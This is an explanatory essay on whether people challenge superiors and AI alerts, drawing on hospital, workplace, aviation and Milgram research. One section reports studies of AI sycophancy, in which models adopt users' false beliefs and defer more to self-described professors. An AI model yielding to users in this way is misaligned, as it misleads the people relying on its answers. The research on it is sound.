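# Whether people challenge AI systems presented as authorities, and whether AI systems challenge people of rank

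## What it means to challenge an authority

People who think a boss or an expert is making a mistake often keep it to themselves. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this habit for decades in settings such as offices and hospitals. They call it *voice* when someone tells a person with power over a decision about a concern, an error or a disagreement, and *silence* when someone has a relevant concern and holds it back. Artificial intelligence adds two versions of this problem. Software now advises workers, sets rules for them and sometimes supervises them, so people have to decide whether to contradict a machine. AI models also answer questions and carry out tasks for people who may be wrong, and who may say they are doctors, professors or managers.

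*AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026) reports a nurse's account of challenging both a human superior and a machine. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital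 would not comment, so the account is Hart's alone, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed her.

The charge nurse had *positional authority*, the right to direct others that comes with a role or rank. The alert had *epistemic authority*, which a person or thing has when people accept what it says because they think it is more likely to be right than they are. A senior hospital doctor usually has both, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a junior obeyed the doctor's rank or trusted the doctor's expertise. In Hart's case, the software had no right to give orders, but a protocol turned its output into an instruction from someone who did. The charge nurse's order was based on the alert and added no new evidence, although it would be easy to mistake it for a second opinion.

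The *authority gradient* is the difference in rank or standing between members of a team. Between two nurses it is fairly shallow. If a senior doctor had given the order, it would have been steeper, and the nurse might have remarked on the catheter more quietly or said nothing.

To *challenge* a decision or an answer is to question or contradict it, and so to ask for a second look. To *override* a recommendation is to replace it with one's own decision. Hart challenged the order and then blocked it by refusing, but it was the physician who overrode the order. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. A nurse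 in that position can challenge the alert but cannot override it herself. A doctor can also override an alert without challenging anyone, by clicking past it.

### The steps of a challenge

Several things had to happen before Hart's patient got a different treatment. Hart had to notice the catheter, understand what it implied, trust that conclusion over the alert and the charge nurse, say so, and persist after hearing the order a second time. Then someone with the power to change the decision had to change it. A challenge can fail at any of these steps. Okuyama and colleagues (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, note that hospital staff who know of a problem often either say nothing or speak and get no response. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, define speaking up as questions or statements made "with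 appropriate persistence until there is a clear resolution", so a nurse who mentions a worry once and then drops it has not met their definition.

Researchers measure different steps in challenging an authority, so comparing their percentages can be misleading. Suppose 100 nurses receive the same wrong order. Eighty notice the error, 60 of those trust their own judgement, 30 speak up, 15 persist, and 10 get the order changed. Researchers could describe this same behaviour by reporting that 30% of all the nurses spoke up, 37.5% of those who noticed the error did, 50% of those who trusted their own judgement did, or 10% of the errors were corrected.

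Published figures on speaking up to superiors measure different things. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, and 34 of them (85%) recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave written scenarios to 1,013 oncology nurses and doctors. Depending on the details of the scenario, 74% to 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who had failed to check a prescription. These results are compatible because the first study counted people who had ever held back, while the second recorded intentions about an error that the researchers had already described, so respondents did not have to notice it themselves. Neither study measured how often people speak up when a superior actually makes a mistake.

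### Doubt and fear

People stay silent mainly because they believe the authority is probably right or because they fear the consequences of speaking up. An onlooker can't tell these reasons apart, since the subordinate goes along in both cases. But a promise that nobody will punish objections does little to encourage a trainee who thinks the professor knows best, and that belief may well be reasonable.

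People often hesitate to challenge an authority both because they doubt their own judgment and because they fear the consequences. For their study of trade-offs in speaking up, Schwappach and Gehring interviewed 32 doctors and nurses in seven Swiss oncology departments. Nearly all of them said that hierarchy made it harder to speak up. They commonly mentioned hierarchy together with experience, saying they questioned their own reading of an incident because the other person had seen so much more. A third also feared consequences such as an angry reaction, a reputation for being difficult or a damaged relationship. Interviews like these can establish that both reasons exist, but not which one would have been enough alone.

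People mostly fear the social consequences of challenging an authority. Among the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 30% worried about a negative label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% about damage to relationships and 22.5% about retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Worry about how others will judge oneself is called *evaluation apprehension*, and it can affect people without any threat of punishment.

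A quarter of the same employees said they stayed silent because speaking up would change nothing, a reason that can apply even to someone who is certain of being right and has nothing to fear. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of rehabilitation staff, found that ineffectiveness was the most common barrier, at 38%, compared with 25% for the unpredictable reaction of the person causing the concern.

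### A cost-benefit rule for speaking

Much of the research on voice treats the choice as a weighing of prospects. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar (2011), in *Speaking Up in Groups*, write that people weigh risks against benefits before they speak, and that two beliefs matter most: whether speaking is safe and whether it will have any effect. Milliken and colleagues compare the process to a "subjective expected utility calculus", in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by how likely it seems. Detert and Burris, two management researchers, used the phrase "affect-laden expectancy-like calculus", which *Calculus of Voice*, an entry in an online guide to psychological safety, takes as its starting point. The common idea fits on one line:

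speak if p × q × b > c

Here p is the chance that one is right, q the chance that others will heed the objection, b the benefit if they do, and c the personal loss from speaking. Any unit works if b and c share it. If p = 0.4, q = 0.5 and b = 10, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. Given the same evidence and doubts, a person who expects a loss of 1 speaks and a person who expects a loss of 3 stays silent.

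Rearranging the rule gives the confidence a person needs before speaking: p must exceed c / (q × b). When c is 1 that threshold is 0.2, and when c is 3 it is 0.6. When c is high, people report only the errors they are fairly sure about and keep their early suspicions to themselves. In medicine, some of those suspicions can be well worth a second look even if they have only a one-in-three chance of being right.

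Rank affects c and q. Milliken and colleagues argue that people in junior positions think bad consequences more likely because they have little power, which raises c, and may also doubt that anyone will take them seriously, which lowers q. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, the expected benefit drops to 0.8, and the nurse stays silent even if c is only 1. Perceived expertise mainly affects p. If q is still 0.5 but p falls from 0.4 to 0.1 because the nurse learns that a famous specialist wrote the order, the expected benefit is 0.5, and the nurse again stays silent if c is 1.

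*Psychological safety*, a shared belief that members of a team can speak up without punishment or humiliation, lowers c. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied a restaurant chain and argued that managers who are open to input make differences in power less noticeable, so employees feel they have less to lose by raising risky ideas. Lowering c from 3 to 1 is enough to make the person in the first example speak, but the nurse who defers to the specialist would still stay silent because of p.

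The remaining term, b, depends on what is at stake. The oncology staff whom Schwappach and Gehring interviewed wondered whether the risk to a patient "justifies" the drawbacks of speaking up, even though the interviewers never used words like "trade-off" or "calculation". This is decent evidence that people reason somewhat as the rule describes. The vast majority wanted to protect patients, but they considered only the benefit to particular patients, and none mentioned the unknown future patients whom a safer routine would protect.

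The rule is simplified, though, because it uses the same c whether the speaker turns out right or wrong, while in many workplaces a mistaken objection does the speaker far more harm. It also treats the terms as separate, but Milliken and colleagues point out that fear inflates c by making bad outcomes come to mind more easily. Sometimes people freeze and stay silent before they can deliberate. Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2009) treat this freezing as separate from the calculation, whereas *Calculus of Voice* treats it as the same calculation done faster. That entry also describes softening, a common middle course in which a person hedges the objection or phrases it as a question. This lowers c, but it may also lower q, because the listener can miss the objection.

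UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding concerns) correlated only very weakly. Voice depended more on whether people thought they could make a difference, while silence depended more on whether they felt safe. An employee can therefore offer many suggestions and still withhold the concern that matters most.

### When one side is a machine

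All four terms might change when the authority is an AI system. Software does not take offence or block a promotion, so c could be close to zero, but the people who bought it or enforce its protocol can do both. Hart's argument, for example, was with a colleague. When Beebe and other nurses at UC Davis raised questions about a wearable monitor, she felt others saw them as resistant to technology, according to Scientific American.

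The chance of being heeded, q, also depends on what is being challenged. A sepsis alert cannot respond to an objection, so the objection has to reach a person with the power to act on it. A chatbot can change its answer at once, but it may do so too readily for the change to mean much. The benefit, b, may be larger than when challenging a human superior, because a fault in a widely used system can recur with many patients. That larger benefit comes only if the objection reaches someone who can correct the system.

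A reputation for accuracy lowers p, and so does an alert that comes without reasons, because the user cannot find the weak point. Experience of false alarms raises p. An intensive care nurse in California told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Clinicians also have evidence that the models lack, such as how a patient walks or answers a question.

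People can trust a machine too much. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output despite evidence against it, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If Hart had given the fluids because of the alert, despite the catheter, that would have been the first form. Overlooking a septic patient because no alert appeared would be the second. An accurate machine may still have little influence on people's decisions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a randomised trial in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software caught more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more of them than dispatchers who did not. They seem to have disregarded the alerts. Hildt suggests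 poor training, lack of trust, missing explanations and frequent false alarms as possible causes, but no study has tested them.

Researchers who study whether AI models challenge people usually use the word *sycophancy*, meaning a model's tendency to agree with or please a user beyond what the evidence warrants. They apply it to rather different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false facts, endorsement of a user's conduct in personal conflicts, support for a user's politics and failure to question how a user frames a problem. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a "fragmented construct". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer moves towards it, and independent judgement suffers as a result. By that definition,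 a model that agrees with a correct user, or is merely polite, is not sycophantic.

Several writers object to the word "sycophancy". A sycophant flatters to gain something, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this presupposes a human with motives. They prefer "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that never ask people how the answers come across. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, propose "complacency", partly to place the blame on the developers who reward agreement and not on the model.

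In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) put a user's false belief into factual questions and told four leading models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, which counts against the idea that the models were seeking the user's approval. The result doesn't show where the tendency came from, since training on ratings that favour agreement could produce a model that agrees whoever is reading. "Complacency" is also an imperfect description, because the models followed false claims from apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user's own, so they were not simply accepting whatever the user typed. "Sycophancy" remains the common term, and it can describe a pattern of answers without implying a motive.

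The disagreement resembles the one about silent subordinates. Shapira and colleagues think a model gives way because it gives too much weight to the user's assertion as evidence, which is closer to doubt than to fear. Their method can also be used to isolate *rank deference*, the part of a model's yielding that is due to the person's stated status or expertise when the claim stays the same. If a model adopts a wrong answer 20% of the time when an unnamed user suggests it and 50% of the time when a self-described professor does, rank deference is 30 percentage points. Some rank deference may be justified, because a pharmacist's training is evidence about a drug dose, but a manager's title is very little evidence about whether a column of figures adds up.

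## Surveys, interviews and accident reports on speaking up to superiors

Much of the research on silence towards human superiors grew out of Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. The units whose staff rated their nurse manager highest tended to have the highest rates of drug errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected.

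Trained investigators counted errors over six months by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists surveyed about their unit, 159 responded. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

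Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence for this comes from how the investigators learned of the errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with the manager's coaching at 0.79. Errors that also showed up in the charts correlated at 0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Good managers therefore seem to have affected what staff would report much more than what an outsider could find in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse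 from a punitive unit who felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledges that nobody could separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light. Some of the well-led units may really have made more errors. Filling in a confidential form after an error is also easier than telling a doctor that an order is wrong. But the study gives a good reason to distrust low counts of reported errors, because a hospital that ranks its units by them may give the best marks to the units where people are most afraid to report.

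### Psychological safety in teams

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined "psychological safety", a term the 1996 paper did not use. Its definition is now the usual one for teams, and it measured psychological safety with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The study covered 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 team members answered the questionnaire. Managers outside each team who received its work rated the team separately. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers, so the questionnaire measured something about the team and not just each person's confidence.

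Safer teams did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, talking about errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's learning and 0.60 when outside managers rated it. Safety also correlated at 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance. That link disappeared once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account, as one would expect if safety helps a team only when it leads people to do these things.

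The 0.80 is probably too high. When people answer both sets of questions on the same form, those who like the team tend to rate everything about it well, which inflates the result. Researchers call this common-method bias. The 0.60 is better evidence because the outside managers had not seen the members' answers. But the managers' ratings of a team's learning and its performance had a correlation of 0.81, and Edmondson concluded that their answers did not properly distinguish the two. Some managers may only have been reporting that they thought well of the team.

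Edmondson surveyed each team only once, so her results also can't show whether people spoke up because they felt safe or came to feel safe after speaking up without harm. She thinks both happen and reinforce each other. If so, the correlation may overstate what a manager would gain by making people feel safer.

Edmondson also observed and interviewed some of the teams. Members of one product-development team doubted a project that management had assigned, but did not question it because they were "worried about getting their hands slapped". According to a summary of *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a team that stained furniture used to respond to criticism by looking for faults in the critic's work, but now thanked people for pointing out drips. A publications team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0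 and 5.9. A member of the team that scored 3.9 said the leader did not want to hear when things were going badly.

Edmondson had also expected people to speak up more when they believed that their team was capable. Once she accounted for safety, this confidence made no difference to the members' own ratings of learning, though it still mattered a little in the outside managers' ratings. This is a weak test of whether people stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, a reason many silent employees give, since a team can be sure of its own ability and still expect the boss to ignore it.

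A team's average score can also hide differences between ranks. University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* describes a survey of 1,100 clinicians in which people of higher status generally felt safer, with doctors first, then nurses, then respiratory therapists. Teams in which this gap was small, or in which everyone felt safer, had better patient outcomes. A team with a doctor who is at ease and a therapist who is afraid might have the same average as one in which both are moderately comfortable, but the frightened therapist may stay silent when the doctor makes a mistake.

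### How much an open manager matters

*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris's study of a restaurant chain, examined whether managers' behaviour predicts speaking up. In the first part, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts described their general manager and reported how often they spoke up. Managers' behaviour, including their openness to input, explained an extra 6% of the variation in speaking up after the researchers controlled for differences such as personality and job satisfaction. Employees' sense of safety accounted for part of this link.

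The second part followed 223 shift managers for ten months. This time Detert and Burris also allowed for how much each person had spoken up at the start, which makes it less likely that outspoken employees had made their managers seem more open. Openness still predicted how much people spoke up, but managers' behaviour now added only 2%. The researchers suggest that this may be near the low end of the true range, because restaurant workers who are unhappy with a manager can easily take their skills to another employer. People who would find it harder to leave might depend more on a manager's openness. The link between openness and speaking up was stronger for shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers.

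Leaders above an employee's immediate boss also influence whether the employee speaks up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) used 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational to examine the influence of both direct supervisors and "skip-level" leaders, who are further up the chain. Employees with an open supervisor may still stay silent if they expect trouble from that supervisor's boss.

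Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension*, pooled the research that had followed Edmondson's. Across eight samples with 4,758 people, they found a correlation of 0.31 between psychological safety and voice, after correcting for imprecise measures. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who feel safer than average also speak up more than average, compared with 50% if there were no link. Many people who feel safe therefore still speak up less than average. The correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was twice as large, at 0.62.

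Even these moderate figures may be inflated. Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected came from different sources, such as an employee's rating of safety and a manager's rating of performance. They compared different kinds of study where they had enough of each:

| What the studies related to psychological safety | Kinds of study compared | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Good relations with leaders, individuals | Same source / different sources | 0.45 / 0.29 |
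| Good relations with leaders, teams | Same source / different sources | 0.44 / 0.15 |
| Task performance, individuals | Subjective rating / objective measure | 0.40 / 0.07 |
| Task performance, individuals | Published / unpublished | 0.54 / 0.19 |

Most of the study features they tested made no significant difference. They argue that the method does not fully explain the relationships, because links between safety and other measures generally shrank but remained when the data came from different sources at different times. The gap between published and unpublished studies is worrying because it suggests that weak results tend to go unpublished.

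A later review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), covered 217 studies from a literature search in October 2021. All relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. This research is also hard to apply to superiors who are wrong, because Detert and Burris define voice as information meant to improve how an organisation functions. Under that definition, suggesting a better seating plan counts as speaking up just as much as telling the manager that the fish has spoiled. A correlation with voice in general may therefore be weak evidence about what people do when speaking up is riskiest.

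### Safety without high standards

A team in which nobody worries about mistakes may just become comfortable, and the correlation of 0.07 with objective performance seems to support this objection. Frazier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pearsall and Ellis (2011) in which teams inclined to judge actions by their results cheated more when they felt psychologically safe. Presumably, members who feel safe raising a concern also feel safe suggesting a dishonest plan.

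Edmondson anticipated part of this objection in 1999, when she wrote that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness" and that it affects performance only through what people do with it. She also expected it to make little difference where a task leaves no room for learning, as on a machine-paced assembly line. The 0.07 is weaker evidence than it looks because the objective measures included course performance, and students' marks seldom depend on contradicting a superior. Among teams, Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference between objective and subjective measures.

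I think the objection is right about performance but mostly irrelevant to whether people speak up. By the cost-benefit rule, people who feel safer will also voice suspicions they are less sure of, so they will raise more correct objections and more mistaken ones. Whether the team does better then depends on how well its members know the work and how carefully they check what they hear. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* reports a similar point from the researcher Hannes Leroy, whose group surveyed 54 nursing teams in Belgium. Leroy cites earlier research indicating that a climate of safety requires leaders both to insist on protocols and to respond constructively to errors. A head nurse can do both by enforcing the rule on checking doses and thanking anyone who admits to skipping a check.

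### Rank in written scenarios

Surveys about teams in general cannot isolate the effect of a superior's rank, because senior and junior people make different mistakes in different settings. To address this, Schwappach and Gehring gave each participating oncology staff member four short accounts of a colleague's error or rule violation. They varied the details between participants, such as whether the account involved a senior or junior doctor and whether a patient was watching.

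The share who said they would speak up ranged from 45% to 96%. People were most reluctant to mention a missed hand disinfection, and the two versions with the lowest scores featured a senior doctor. In a scenario about a lumbar puncture, in which a needle goes into the lower spine, making the doctor senior lowered the average likelihood of speaking up by a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Seniority made no difference when a nurse broke a rule while preparing medication.

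Other details mattered about as much as rank. The presence of several other staff lowered the average by 0.37 points when a senior doctor had signed a faulty prescription. A watching patient lowered it by 0.28 points for the missed hand disinfection, perhaps because staff did not want to damage the patient's trust. Learning that colleagues had already discussed the same violation to no effect lowered it by 0.28 points for medication preparation, but not for the lumbar puncture. So some people seem to give up after a colleague's attempt has failed.

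In the same study, staff without a managerial role rated the possible harm to patients about the same as managers did, so they were not staying silent because they saw less danger. But they were more uncomfortable about speaking up and found it harder to decide what to do. The odds that a manager reported discomfort were about half those of other staff, and the odds that a manager expected to speak up were 1.7 times as high. Once Schwappach and Gehring allowed for discomfort, difficulty in deciding and the other details, having a managerial role no longer made a significant difference to the likelihood of speaking up. Each extra point of difficulty reduced that likelihood about twice as much as each extra point of discomfort. Uncertainty about what to do therefore seems to matter at least as much as fear in keeping junior staff silent.

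These are answers to imaginary cases, given by people with time to think. Schwappach and Gehring warn that respondents may have wanted to look good, and say they don't know whether the answers match what people do on a ward. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages, because a wish to look good should raise the answers to every version. But if people are especially unwilling to admit that a senior doctor would silence them, the study understates the effect of rank.

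A smaller survey from Saudi Arabia found only a modest difference by rank. Alshamrani, Basalamah and colleagues (2025), in *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, gave 81 residents and interns a scenario in which a clinician touches a non-sterile part of an ultrasound machine and then reaches for a catheter. About 67% said they were likely to raise the matter with a nurse, 59% with an intern, 57% with an attending radiologist (a fully qualified senior doctor) and 56% with a resident.

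The researchers read this as a sign that hierarchy discourages trainees. The evidence is weak because the figures for nurses and attending radiologists differ by only eight people, and the figure for residents was slightly lower than the one for attendings. Alshamrani and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear from the article whether the nurse or radiologist was the person who made the mistake or the person the trainee would tell about it. Correcting a senior doctor and asking one for help can take quite different amounts of courage. The two hospitals differed more clearly. Trainees at one were significantly more likely than those at the other to say that colleagues encouraged them to speak up and that doing so led to change. This fits Edmondson's finding that the local climate can vary a great deal within the same profession.

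### Unchallenged captains

Unlike these surveys, aviation accident reports record what people did when a superior was making a mistake. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1994) examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was at the controls in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers commonly take turns to fly. First officers may be slower to correct a captain than captains are to correct a first officer, or captains may keep the more difficult flights for themselves. The Board's category of failures to monitor or challenge also combines pilots who noticed an error and kept quiet with pilots who never noticed it, and only the first group was silent in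 the sense used here.

Accident files also leave out every flight on which a challenge worked. Suppose captains make 1,000 serious errors, first officers challenge 800 of them, and the captains correct all but 10 of those 800. Of the 210 errors left uncorrected, 200 were never challenged. If each uncorrected error is equally likely to end in an accident, first officers will have stayed silent in about 95% of the accidents, even though they challenged 80% of the errors. The Board's figures are good evidence that silence is dangerous, but they can't show how common it is.

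Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline about situations in which they had had a safety concern. They had spoken up in only about half. Their reasons for silence included fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and a sense of futility, much like the reasons office workers and hospital staff give. In the oncology study, by comparison, 81% of answers favoured speaking up. The comparison is rough because the jobs and questions differ, but the gap is consistent with people finding it easier to imagine objecting than to do it. Recall can also bias the airline figure downward, because people easily forget a quick correction that caused no trouble.

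In 2003 the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha was worried about damage to the space shuttle Columbia but did not say so at a meeting led by Linda Ham, the manager in charge of the mission team. The shuttle later broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. In an interview recounted on a University of Washington page, Rocha said that he "just couldn't do it" because he was "too low down" and Ham was "way up here". He gave this explanation months afterwards, when he knew how the flight had ended, and nobody can tell whether speaking up at that meeting would have saved the crew.

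Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, studied transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that crew members had voiced a safety concern in all but two. This is compatible with the Safety Board's finding, because the Board counted accidents in which at least one error went unchallenged, while the later study counted accidents in which anyone raised at least one concern. A first officer may mention the weather early on and then say nothing as the captain continues a bad approach, or may object clearly and have the captain carry on. Researchers cannot tell from accident recordings how often captains listen, for the same reason that they cannot tell from accident files how often first officers speak, but the recordings do show that an objection does not protect a flight if the person in command ignores it.

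## Experiments in which a superior is wrong

In an experiment, researchers can script the superior's mistake, so they know every participant faced it and can count how many objected. They can also change one thing about the superior, such as how friendly he is, and keep the mistake the same. Surveys depend on what people remember or imagine, and accident files leave out errors that someone corrected in time.

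### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the most famous experiments of this kind in 1961 and 1962. A member of the public who had volunteered for a study of memory was made the "teacher". The "learner", who sat in another room, was an actor posing as a second volunteer. Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine that seemed to deliver electric shocks, starting at 15 volts and ending at 450. The learner received no shocks, but in the standard version he screamed and eventually stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four set prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

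In the standard version, 25 of 40 teachers (62.5%) went all the way to 450 volts. Textbooks tend to report this figure, but Milgram ran 23 versions and obedience varied enormously between them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 versions in which reaching 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) reached the last switch. Some of the most informative versions were these:

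| What Milgram changed | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves and tells the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to stop | 4 of 20 (20%) |
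| The participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| The experimenter leaves another "volunteer" in charge, who sets the shocks | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Hardly anyone gave the strongest shocks unless ordered to, which counts against the idea that the volunteers simply enjoyed hurting people. Obedience also fell sharply when companions refused or a second experimenter objected. In either situation, a participant no longer had to be the first to disagree and could see that stopping was reasonable.

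The standing of the authority mattered less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram repeated the study in a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, 19 of 40 people (47.5%) obeyed. The Bridgeport study copied a Yale version in which the learner mentioned heart trouble. At Yale, 65% obeyed in that version with one pair of actors and 50% with another, so replacing the actors made almost as much difference as leaving the university, though many accounts attribute the lower Bridgeport figure to the loss of Yale's prestige. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together, the prestige of the setting had no significant effect. They even found higher obedience when the authority was only a fellow volunteer, though they think this result may be unreliable. In the version with a volunteer in charge, 55% obeyed, but only 20 people took part, so the true rate could be well above or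 below that. Their obedience is still hard to explain by expertise, because the person in charge seemed to know no more than the participant.

Milgram counted only refusals as disobedience. Many of his participants protested but continued when the experimenter urged them on. In the terms used for nurses and doctors, they challenged the order but did not override it. A study that counted spoken doubts would have found that far fewer than 62.5% of participants stayed silent. Researchers who later adapted the procedure to AI models also have to distinguish protesting from refusing.

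### Why Milgram's participants continued

Milgram thought that people who take orders can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and feel little responsibility for what they do. His own data fit this only loosely. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that his fully obedient participants assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. They answered after the session, however, when guilt may have changed how they saw it.

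According to a rival account, "engaged followership", participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. The psychologists who proposed it point out that the fourth prompt, the only plain order, always led to refusal, while the politer ones generally worked. *Shock Treatment*, a 2015 paper by supporters of this account, similarly argues that Nazi officials knew what they were doing and believed in it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's view, reply that a polite request from someone in authority can feel like an order. They add that the fourth prompt would annoy anyone, because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

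The tape recordings of the sessions have complicated both accounts. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an analysis of 140 sessions in which the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire or bully people. When he did argue, participants tended to leave. According to Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, a more recent analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy covers 136 sessions. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that the obedient participants often broke the rules of the memory test, for example by pressing a switch without first announcing the voltage. This makes it hard to see them as dedicated assistants to science. They may have been too upset to follow the procedure, or have wanted to finish as quickly as possible.

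A third explanation is that people dreaded a confrontation. Milgram noted that participants were afraid of seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped. In an analysis that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of about 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping required a clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% in versions where it did not. But participants who could stop without a clash often had no direct order to defy, which may explain much of the difference. This fear of confrontation resembles the evaluation apprehension that employees describe, and it would explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room.

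Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports an analysis that concluded most participants doubted the learner was in real danger. If so, they had a sensible reason to continue, because they trusted the university not to endanger anyone, and the study shows trust in an institution more than willingness to harm.

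Modern replications suggest that the basic result was not peculiar to the 1960s, but ethical rules force researchers to stop early. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2006 with safeguards and found obedience "only slightly lower" than Milgram's, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. A replication quoted by Econlib (2017) reported that seeing one other person refuse had no apparent effect, whereas only 10% of participants obeyed to the end in Milgram's version with two rebels. One rebel may be too few, or the effect may depend on the rebels staying in the room.

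Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment used 80 Polish volunteers and stopped at 150 volts. Among those who did the usual task, 36 of 40 (90%) went that far. Among those who had first spent eight minutes teaching the learner his answers, 31 of 40 (77.5%) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had taught the learner needed significantly more prompting. These percentages cannot be compared with Milgram's 62.5%, because some of those who reached 150 volts would have refused later.

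### A doctor on the telephone

Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested nurses in real hospitals without telling them they were in an experiment. A man the nurse had never met telephoned the ward, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital rules prohibited telephone orders of this kind, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The pills were harmless. Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug, and an observer stopped each of them before she reached the patient.

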